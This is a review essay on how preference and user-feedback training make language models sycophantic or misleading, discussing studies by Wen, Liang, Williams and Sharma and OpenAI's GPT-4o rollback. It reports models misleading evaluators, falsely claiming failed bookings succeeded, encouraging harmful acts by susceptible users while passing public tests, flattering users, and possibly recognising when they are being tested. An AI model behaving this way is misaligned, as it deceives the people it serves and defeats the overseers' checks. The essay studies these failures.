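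Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and because of the cost of computing they made several changes at once. They also didn't ask anyone to judge the new answers, so the rerun shows a change in the model but not its effect on human judgement. The model was still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and nobody knows whether those errors had become more convincing.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues restored both faults, shortening the stories and hiding them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered for learning the right answers. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They attribute that pattern entirely to the two faults, but since the faults alone didn't reproduce it, the older model or its instructions must have contributed too. Their test for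 the problem is also stricter than the original claim, because it requires accuracy to fall, while the original claim was that approval rose and correctness stayed the same.

The evidence on programs is less clear. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense programs, which would explain why people found them hard to read. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, and in the version of their audit on the forum LessWrong (2025), they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of its effect. The reward for programs also didn't have the same blind spot, since it was based on real tests, though too few of them.

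### The reply and what remains

Wen and colleagues replied in the same forum post that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer they judge. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still do this. They described their work as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, saying they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

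The point about limited time is fair, but the study's evaluators had three minutes with the passage, enough to at least search it for a suspicious quotation, while the reward model received none of it. The paper also presented its training as standard practice, which led readers to expect a realistic set-up. Chandna and colleagues complain that it never mentioned the passage was missing from the reward model's inputs. A table in an appendix does list those inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't comment on this. The same table omits the passage from the inputs of the model answering the questions, which did receive part of it.

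It is undisputed that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the audit undermines the inference that ordinary preference training has the same effect, at least for the reading questions. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that training against a judge who can't check an answer can produce errors that also get past people who can. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates, in theory, an incentive to mislead, and that training on user feedback has caused such behaviour in products. They doubt that the experiment shows much about how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' judgements in the usual way.

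The importance of the narrower conclusion depends on how often real training resembles the faulty set-up. Developers would not normally hide the source text from a reward model on purpose, but raters often lack the means to check an answer, as Lang and colleagues assumed in their theory. Wen and colleagues point out that public votes on chatbots often come from anonymous visitors who may spend about a minute on a comparison. An AI judge that grades an answer about a patient's symptoms without access to medical sources would also have little means of checking it.

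### Learning to say yes

A customer who rates a shop's service often can't tell whether the answer they got was true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this case without a hidden fault in the set-up. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

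Liang and colleagues simulated shopping conversations in which a customer looks for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer sees only the prices of three products and has to ask the assistant about the rest. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, because that is the one the customer would most like to have the feature. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios the product had the feature, in a third it didn't, and in a third the assistant had no information.

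The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant had been told | Said yes before training (%) | Said yes after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

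For the customer, a yes loses most of its value. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the product has or lacks the feature, and the assistant has the information. Before training, it says yes 7.4 times as often when the product has the feature, so its yes should make her 88 per cent sure. After training the ratio is 1.4, and she should be only 59 per cent sure:

0.978 / (0.978 + 0.679) = 0.59

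If she trusts it as much as she would have trusted the earlier version, she will be overconfident by 29 percentage points. These figures describe only what the model claimed, so they don't show whether real customers would do this.

Training might have led the model to misjudge the products, or to stop reporting what it had correctly judged. To separate these possibilities, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it gave to each claim being true. They call this the model's internal belief. They then measured how closely its statements to customers followed these probabilities:

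Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model gives to a claim, y is 1 if it tells the customer the claim is true and 0 if it says it is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, the correlation is -0.99 but the index is still 0.01. The formula deliberately ignores the sign of the correlation, because a model that consistently lies is not indifferent to the truth.

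The index measures indifference better than it measures exaggeration. If the model asserts every claim except the one with a probability of 0.1, the index is only 0.35, even though the model has told the customer something it considers 80 per cent likely to be false. If the model asserts every claim, the index is undefined. The table of claims is therefore a more direct guide to the harm.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training mostly left the model's probabilities intact and changed its answers. Positive claims increased especially where the model gave them a low probability. If that is right, teaching the model more facts about the products wouldn't help much, because the problem lies in its answers. By contrast, the reading model of Wen and colleagues seldom had the information it needed.

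Bullshit can also take forms that aren't false. Liang and colleagues tested for four of them across 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles. One is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, as when an assistant praises an investment fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. The others are empty rhetoric, vague wording such as "many experts say", and claims without evidence. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF made paltering both more frequent and more harmful. Checking what an assistant says may not expose paltering, because a customer who looks up the fund's past returns will find that the assistant described them correctly.

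A language model did the classifying, and its labels matched the majority verdict of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. But the judges agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shopping results are more reliable because each product either had the feature or didn't.

They also come from small models in an artificial setting that puts honesty and satisfaction at odds. The reward for immediate satisfaction comes before the customer takes the television home, and feedback given after the consequences are known might have different effects. Within those limits, the experiment is a clear case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which training favours behaviour that looks better than it is. It shows a change in the model but doesn't establish how often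 customers would see through the deception.

### When warmth brings errors with it

Training can also make a model less accurate even when nobody rewards it for persuading or satisfying anyone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied how learning only a friendlier style affects a model's accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with eight billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

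The original and warm versions then answered four sets of questions, and the warm versions made more errors on every set. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions is below that range.

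The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The woman with the cold felt ill and believed in antibiotics, so her message was close to the kind on which the warm versions did worst.

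Ibrahim and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the loss of accuracy after extra training. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. General damage to the models is therefore an unlikely cause. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

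The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most informative control trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If rewriting replies or retraining on them had caused the errors, the cold models' error rates should have risen as the warm models' did. The comparison doesn't completely isolate warmth, because the cold replies were also more direct, and directness alone might help a model contradict a user.

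Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy. The effect was smaller and less consistent, although it reached 14 points for one model when the user stated a false belief.

These changes came from training by imitation rather than by approval, so the experiment doesn't test preference training directly. It does suggest that if raters reward warmth, as the hypothesis supposes, training may raise the error rate as a side effect, even when raters don't prefer errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns to sound warm also learns to be reluctant to contradict people. They consider it equally possible that earlier preference training had linked warmth with this reluctance, because raters chose warm answers over correct ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since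 all five models had already been through the later stages of training.

This is again evidence about the model rather than its readers. People confirmed that the new replies seemed warmer, but nobody tested whether readers were more likely to believe them. If warmth made readers less careful, there would be more errors and readers would catch a smaller share of them. If readers were just as careful, they would catch some of the additional errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to commercial assistants. Messages that combine a factual question with sadness and a false belief may be rare, and developers with more elaborate training might avoid the trade-off.

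### Training a model to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how far conversations with language models, some of them trained to be more persuasive, shifted people's political opinions. Where training or instructions made a model more persuasive, its factual claims also tended to become less accurate. However, a change of opinion doesn't show how carefully someone checked the model's claims.

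Training a model to persuade is different from training it to be useful. A persuader succeeds when someone's opinion moves in the chosen direction, whether or not that person wanted to hear the argument. An assistant that people rate for usefulness succeeds when they feel it has met their request, and it can earn a high rating by leaving a correct opinion alone. The two goals can conflict, because training to persuade rewards a model for changing people's minds, while a reward for approval can favour agreeing with them. The assistant only had to agree with the woman with the cold, whereas a persuasive model would have had to change her mind.

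## What happens when models learn from their own users?

Users can help train an assistant by tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under its replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons developers want these ratings. They are free, they come from the people whose satisfaction brings in revenue, and they can show what a particular person likes.

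Users often can't check the answers they rate. They also aren't rating accuracy alone, because a reply can comfort or embarrass them. If a question contains a mistake, the user who asked it probably believes the mistake. Users also tend to rate a reply immediately, before they have acted on it.

Williams and colleagues add that a model trained on annotators' ratings usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. But a conversation reveals a good deal about the user, so training on users' feedback can teach the model to treat different people differently.

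### Rating answers to your own questions

Shapira and colleagues call training "author-coupled" when people rate answers to their own prompts. They conjecture that this makes reward models and assistants more sycophantic than training on independent people's ratings does, because someone who writes a mistaken question is more likely than an independent rater to believe the mistake.

The size of the difference would depend on how many raters share the mistake. Suppose that people who believe antibiotics cure colds choose the agreeing reply 85 per cent of the time, and people who know better choose it 35 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 90 per cent of users who ask the mistaken question believe it, compared with 20 per cent of annotators. The agreeing reply then wins this share of comparisons:

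users: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

annotators: 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.45

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the users' choices would score agreement 1.39 points above correction, while one fitted to the annotators' choices would score it 0.20 points below. If 20 per cent of the base policy's answers agree, training with β = 1 would raise the rate to 50 per cent with the users' ratings and lower it to 17 per cent with the annotators'. Believers' tastes are the same in both groups, as are non-believers', and the groups differ only in how many people are mistaken.

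Shapira and colleagues' main experiments measure existing reward models and don't compare the two kinds of rater. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that Chatbot Arena voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims more than HH-RLHF annotators did. But Williams and colleagues point out that those annotators were also talking to the model themselves. They too were rating answers to their own prompts, though they were paid to write them and may not have believed what they wrote. The difference may therefore have more to do with whether raters meant what they wrote than with whether they wrote the prompts themselves.

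A cleaner test would be to show the same pairs of answers to the person who asked and to independent raters, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. If the two models favored sycophantic answers to a similar degree, replacing users with independent raters would do little to reduce sycophancy.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a model might learn from users' ratings without exposing real people to the result. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. Each round of training made the model more likely to give replies like the highly rated ones and less likely to give replies like the badly rated ones. The updated model then held new conversations for the next round. They used a training method called Kahneman–Tversky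 optimisation, which needs only separate examples of good and bad replies. This suits thumbs-up data because users rarely see two answers to compare.

The researchers wrote four kinds of scenario, with 128,000 different openings in all. In each, they gave users a plausible reason to reward bad behaviour.

| Scenario | Why the ratings were unreliable | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes an urge to do something harmful | The user wanted encouragement | Encourage the user and leave out the risks |
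| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | The user couldn't see the failure | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Users who went ahead enjoyed it at first | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| A user asks a political question | The user liked hearing their own view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

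Such ratings didn't guarantee this outcome, since the method could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce, and the model behaved well in nearly all the scenarios at the start. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The first scenario unrealistically assumes that everyone rewards encouragement, when many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users susceptible, and described them in the opening text as gullible or dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this in a further test where the opening text didn't call anyone gullible, so it could pick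 up other cues.

The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, which helps to explain why such a small group was enough. If a prompt reveals that the user is susceptible, the other 98 per cent of users' approval of honest answers doesn't affect the result for that prompt. At the exact optimum, the size of the group would make no difference. In practice, the model needs enough examples to learn to recognise the group, and 2 per cent of users evidently provided enough.

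#### Would anyone have noticed?

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained on users who were all susceptible. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 80 per cent of conversations with the susceptible 2 per cent of users and never with anyone else. It would then behave badly in 1.6 per cent of all conversations, and a tester who read 100 of them at random would have a 20 per cent chance of finding no problem. A tester who used a fixed list of questions, all unlike those a susceptible user would ask, would find no problem however long the list was.

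Adding ordinary safety training made detection harder. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, using them for up to three quarters of the data. The harmful behaviour declined only a little, but the models did better on the public tests, so a developer might have concluded the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to raising doubts about whether the user should travel. The user would eventually discover a missing ticket, but might never learn why the assistant had questioned the trip.

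When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. The training had not rewarded such reasoning directly. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces an answer, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. But it suggests that checking the reasoning for signs of bad motives could fail to catch harmful advice.

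The experiment supports the claim that training a model on approval strengthens the traits that win approval. It doesn't test whether people reward those traits, because Williams and colleagues built that assumption into their simulated users. They concede that the third scenario is unrealistic and answer the wider objection by saying that only a small minority of real users need to give such ratings. That is plausible, but a real product collects many other signals, and a minority's ratings might be too noisy or too rare for a model to learn from.

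### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gave more detail about the training and the decision to launch.

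OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory also seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

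Adding a signal can have this effect even if no one lowers the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the total weight, the correction still leads by 0.25 points (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2). If its weight rises to 40 per cent, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points. Several changes that each reduce the correction's lead could look harmless separately but together reverse the preference.

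#### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

Some expert testers, who talked to the model to form an impression of it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems. The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers. It followed the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

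The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured approval. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of honesty, the fault would have looked like an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users. The one it released, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. This was best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers, and it would have favoured a flattering candidate even if the training had used no thumbs-up ratings.

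The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and many users immediately complained that the assistant was praising absurd ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

Those complaints are some evidence that people notice agreeable answers, at least when the flattery is this blatant. But users in the A/B test saw the same flattery and, on average, preferred it. The people who complained in public may have been unusually alert, or the mockery may have spread because a few striking examples were easy to share. Neither the complaints nor the test results show how carefully people checked the answers they received.

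#### What can OpenAI's account establish?

Only OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed. Its admission that it overrode its own testers is credible because it is embarrassing, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same thing. Flattery increased when the update arrived, so something in the update probably caused it.

The accounts are much weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI made several changes together and called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It described no comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal. It said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but without a sycophancy evaluation it couldn't have known whether any of them made the model more sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company also concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that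 users liked. This confirms what OpenAI believed, but it isn't an independent test.

Sycophancy also came before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March people were already emailing OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The new thumbs signal can explain why the problem got worse in April, but not why it existed in March. OpenAI's first account mentions ratings as a routine part of its training, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

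The two accounts also differ on what warnings there were. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they give different impressions of how much the problem surprised the company.

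Later accounts make the cause sound more certain than OpenAI did. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, write that OpenAI's statement showed that human raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers and that the reward model had learned to prefer them. In its two posts, OpenAI said the shift probably came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings combined with other changes. The episode is evidence that a signal from users can upset a balance that other rewards had kept. It is weaker evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy, though it is often cited as proof of that.

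#### After the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block its launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, test some models on volunteers first, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That last change alters the target of training but still relies on satisfaction, and a person may stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

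GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default in August 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold. Even with better evaluations, OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please people. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

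### What real conversations show

Anthropic has published the largest direct evidence on how people rate such exchanges. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "situational disempowerment", in which a person forms inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

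To protect privacy, language models read the conversations in place of human reviewers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe on each kind of potential. For distorted beliefs, "severe" covers replies that confirm a delusion or supply invented information, while failing to correct a small factual error counts as mild.

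Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The woman with the cold had an ordinary mistaken belief about antibiotics, not a delusion, so an assistant that accepted it would probably count as mild or moderate under these definitions. The one-in-1,300 figure measures extreme cases, so it would exclude her case and does not estimate how often assistants let common errors pass.

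In the moderate and severe cases, sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting beliefs, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. Most of these users sought validation and built on what they received, and few tested the claims against anything else. That resembles the lack of scrutiny Maynard describes, but the researchers selected these conversations because something seemed wrong with them. The data would not show people who checked an answer elsewhere and moved on.

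In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, the user's words or actions suggested that they had adopted a false belief. Some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound, since many people who are misled never realise it or don't come back to say so.

#### How users rated these exchanges

The researchers studied more than 500,000 exchanges from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds of potential and, the researchers report, across subjects.

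Among users who had apparently already come to harm, those who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had gone against their own values, by acting on the assistant's words or accepting its value judgements, gave far fewer. The difference is partly built into the definitions, because the researchers often identified the second group by their expressions of regret. Even so, it illustrates how user feedback is limited, since people can mark down a harm only after they notice it.

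These ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone in distress might give a thumbs-up because the assistant was patient, whatever it said about their suspicions. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

A developer can also keep users' tastes from passing directly into the model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers changed the rate of disempowering replies little.

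The rate of sycophancy should have risen if the preference model had favored sycophancy, as the thumbs data appeared to. It did not rise, which is evidence against the simple view that any training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. But the preference model was supposed to favor honest answers, and it did not lower the rate either, so it would leave in place whatever tendency the assistant already had. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result may not hold for everyday requests.

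The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new models. It was gradual, and it could reflect a change in who gave feedback or in how willing people were to confide in an assistant. As models make fewer plain errors, users also submit fewer complaints about them, which raises the share of all other rated conversations.

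All these figures depend on Claude's ratings of conversations with Claude. More than 95 per cent of those ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors could greatly distort their measured rate. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

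### How sycophantic are current assistants?

Developers report large reductions in sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists GPT-4o's sycophancy score on OpenAI's offline test as 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 (64 per cent lower) and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers (72 per cent lower). According to a fact-checking note on a personal website, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic developed.

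A percentage reduction doesn't show how much sycophancy remains. A fall from 40 to 10 per cent of answers and a fall from 4 to 1 per cent are both reductions of 75 per cent. The two companies' figures also can't be compared, because each company chose its own test conversations and definition of a sycophantic reply.

An outside test put two OpenAI models in the opposite order to the one OpenAI's test would suggest. In results from April 2026 listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, GPT-5.2 had a sycophancy rate of 53 per cent and GPT-4o had 34 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had 68 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 53 and Llama 4 Scout 16. If each model faced 100 independent test items, the 19-point gap between the OpenAI models has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

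The outside test doesn't show that OpenAI's is wrong. GPT-5.2 is a later model than the ones in OpenAI's comparison, and the GPT-4o in the outside test may not be the version OpenAI used as its baseline. The tests may also measure different behaviour, since the studies of open models found that a model can resist a false claim in a question and still give way when the user objects. A leaderboard that lists a single rate for 100 items is also weak evidence by itself. The safest reading is that assistants have become less sycophantic on their developers' tests, and that nobody has shown how far the improvement extends beyond them.

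More recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also claim progress. Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but added a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. The phrase suggests a concern that models can overcorrect. An assistant that objects to every idea would do well on a test that counts only agreement, but its objections would be no better a guide to the truth than flattery. A useful measure has to record whether the model agrees with users when they are right and disagrees when they are wrong.

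Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states in its summary that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. That finding covers many kinds of behaviour, so it can't substitute for a sycophancy rate. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and six days later added a more general warning. It wrote that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh this result alongside evidence that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

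Outsiders could check these claims best with real conversations, especially if failures are concentrated among a few users, as in the simulations of Williams and colleagues. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes how Anthropic let independent researchers use a large set of Claude conversations to investigate their own questions. The researchers found some friction between user and assistant in nearly half of the conversations, which often led people to clarify what they wanted. But Anthropic kept the raw data, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every output, so even the independent findings depend on the company whose product they assess.

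## Do people check less when an assistant is fluent, confident or agreeable?

Conversation logs record what people typed to an assistant, but not whether they looked anything up elsewhere. Finding that out takes an experiment, and most experiments measure something easier, such as how much people liked an answer.

### Liking, believing, checking and telling apart

The woman with the cold might like the reply about antibiotics, believe it or look it up, and she might be good or bad at telling such replies from sound ones. These don't always go together. She can like a reply that she doubts, and she can look it up and still believe it because the website she finds repeats the mistake. The only direct measures of vigilance are whether people check and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. A rise in belief isn't a sign of carelessness if the answer is sound.

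Kubsch uses two terms from signal detection theory to describe a listener's judgement. Her sensitivity is how well she tells sound answers from unsound ones, and her criterion is how readily she accepts answers in general. Suppose she accepts 80 per cent of an assistant's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. The odds that she accepts an answer are then 4 to 1 if it is right and 2 to 3 if it is wrong, a ratio of six. If a friendlier manner doubles both odds, she will accept 89 per cent of right answers and 57 per cent of wrong ones. The ratio is still six, so by this measure she tells right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but she accepts both more readily.

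Whether that harms her depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right nine times in ten, then out of 100 answers she will accept eight more correct ones and fewer than two more wrong ones. If it is right half the time, she will accept about four more correct answers and nine more wrong ones out of 100.

Checking is also harder to observe than belief. Kubsch points out that a questionnaire can't detect checks people failed to make, because they have nothing to report. Asking them to evaluate an answer doesn't work either, since the request prompts a check they might otherwise have skipped. The best evidence is a record of what people do when nobody has asked them to check.

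### What fluency and agreement do to belief

Maynard cites Fazio and colleagues (2015) as evidence that easy reading makes a statement seem true, even to people who know better. Fazio and colleagues call this effect "knowledge neglect". Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an assistant's answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Both results concern belief, and neither shows whether people would have checked what they read.

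Conversation may also make errors harder to notice. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible in a conversation than as static text, and were worse at detecting its inaccuracies. The second finding is needed because greater belief alone wouldn't show that people were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information.

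*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises the main experiments on agreement, by Rathje and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2025). After brief conversations with sycophantic models, Rathje's participants held more extreme attitudes, were more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the models again. Cheng's participants, who dealt with conflicts between people, became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

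That last rating comes closest to measuring vigilance. A listener who thinks a sycophantic assistant is unbiased may count its agreement as an independent opinion, and the rise in certainty suggests that many participants did. But people can also become more certain because an assistant gives them arguments they hadn't thought of, and these measures don't separate the two causes.

### Do people look things up?

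Having an assistant at all seems to reduce checking. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues describe, people who answered medical questions with the help of AI looked at other sources less often than people without it, and got fewer answers right. Participants reported their own searches, which is an unreliable measure. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study in which people who used ChatGPT to choose among several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, but chose just as well.

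People seldom check an assistant's sources, even when it links to them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which covered several assistants, people using ChatGPT consulted references the most, but they hovered over one only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked about 12 per cent of the time. People were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. The paper doesn't compare these rates with those for a plainer or less fluent assistant, so it doesn't show whether an assistant's manner is the reason people check so little.

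#### Changing only the manner

Yazan and colleagues varied how warmly a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered factual questions. They gave 199 people six questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and every participant saw three wrong answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either neutral answers or the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could open a web search with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

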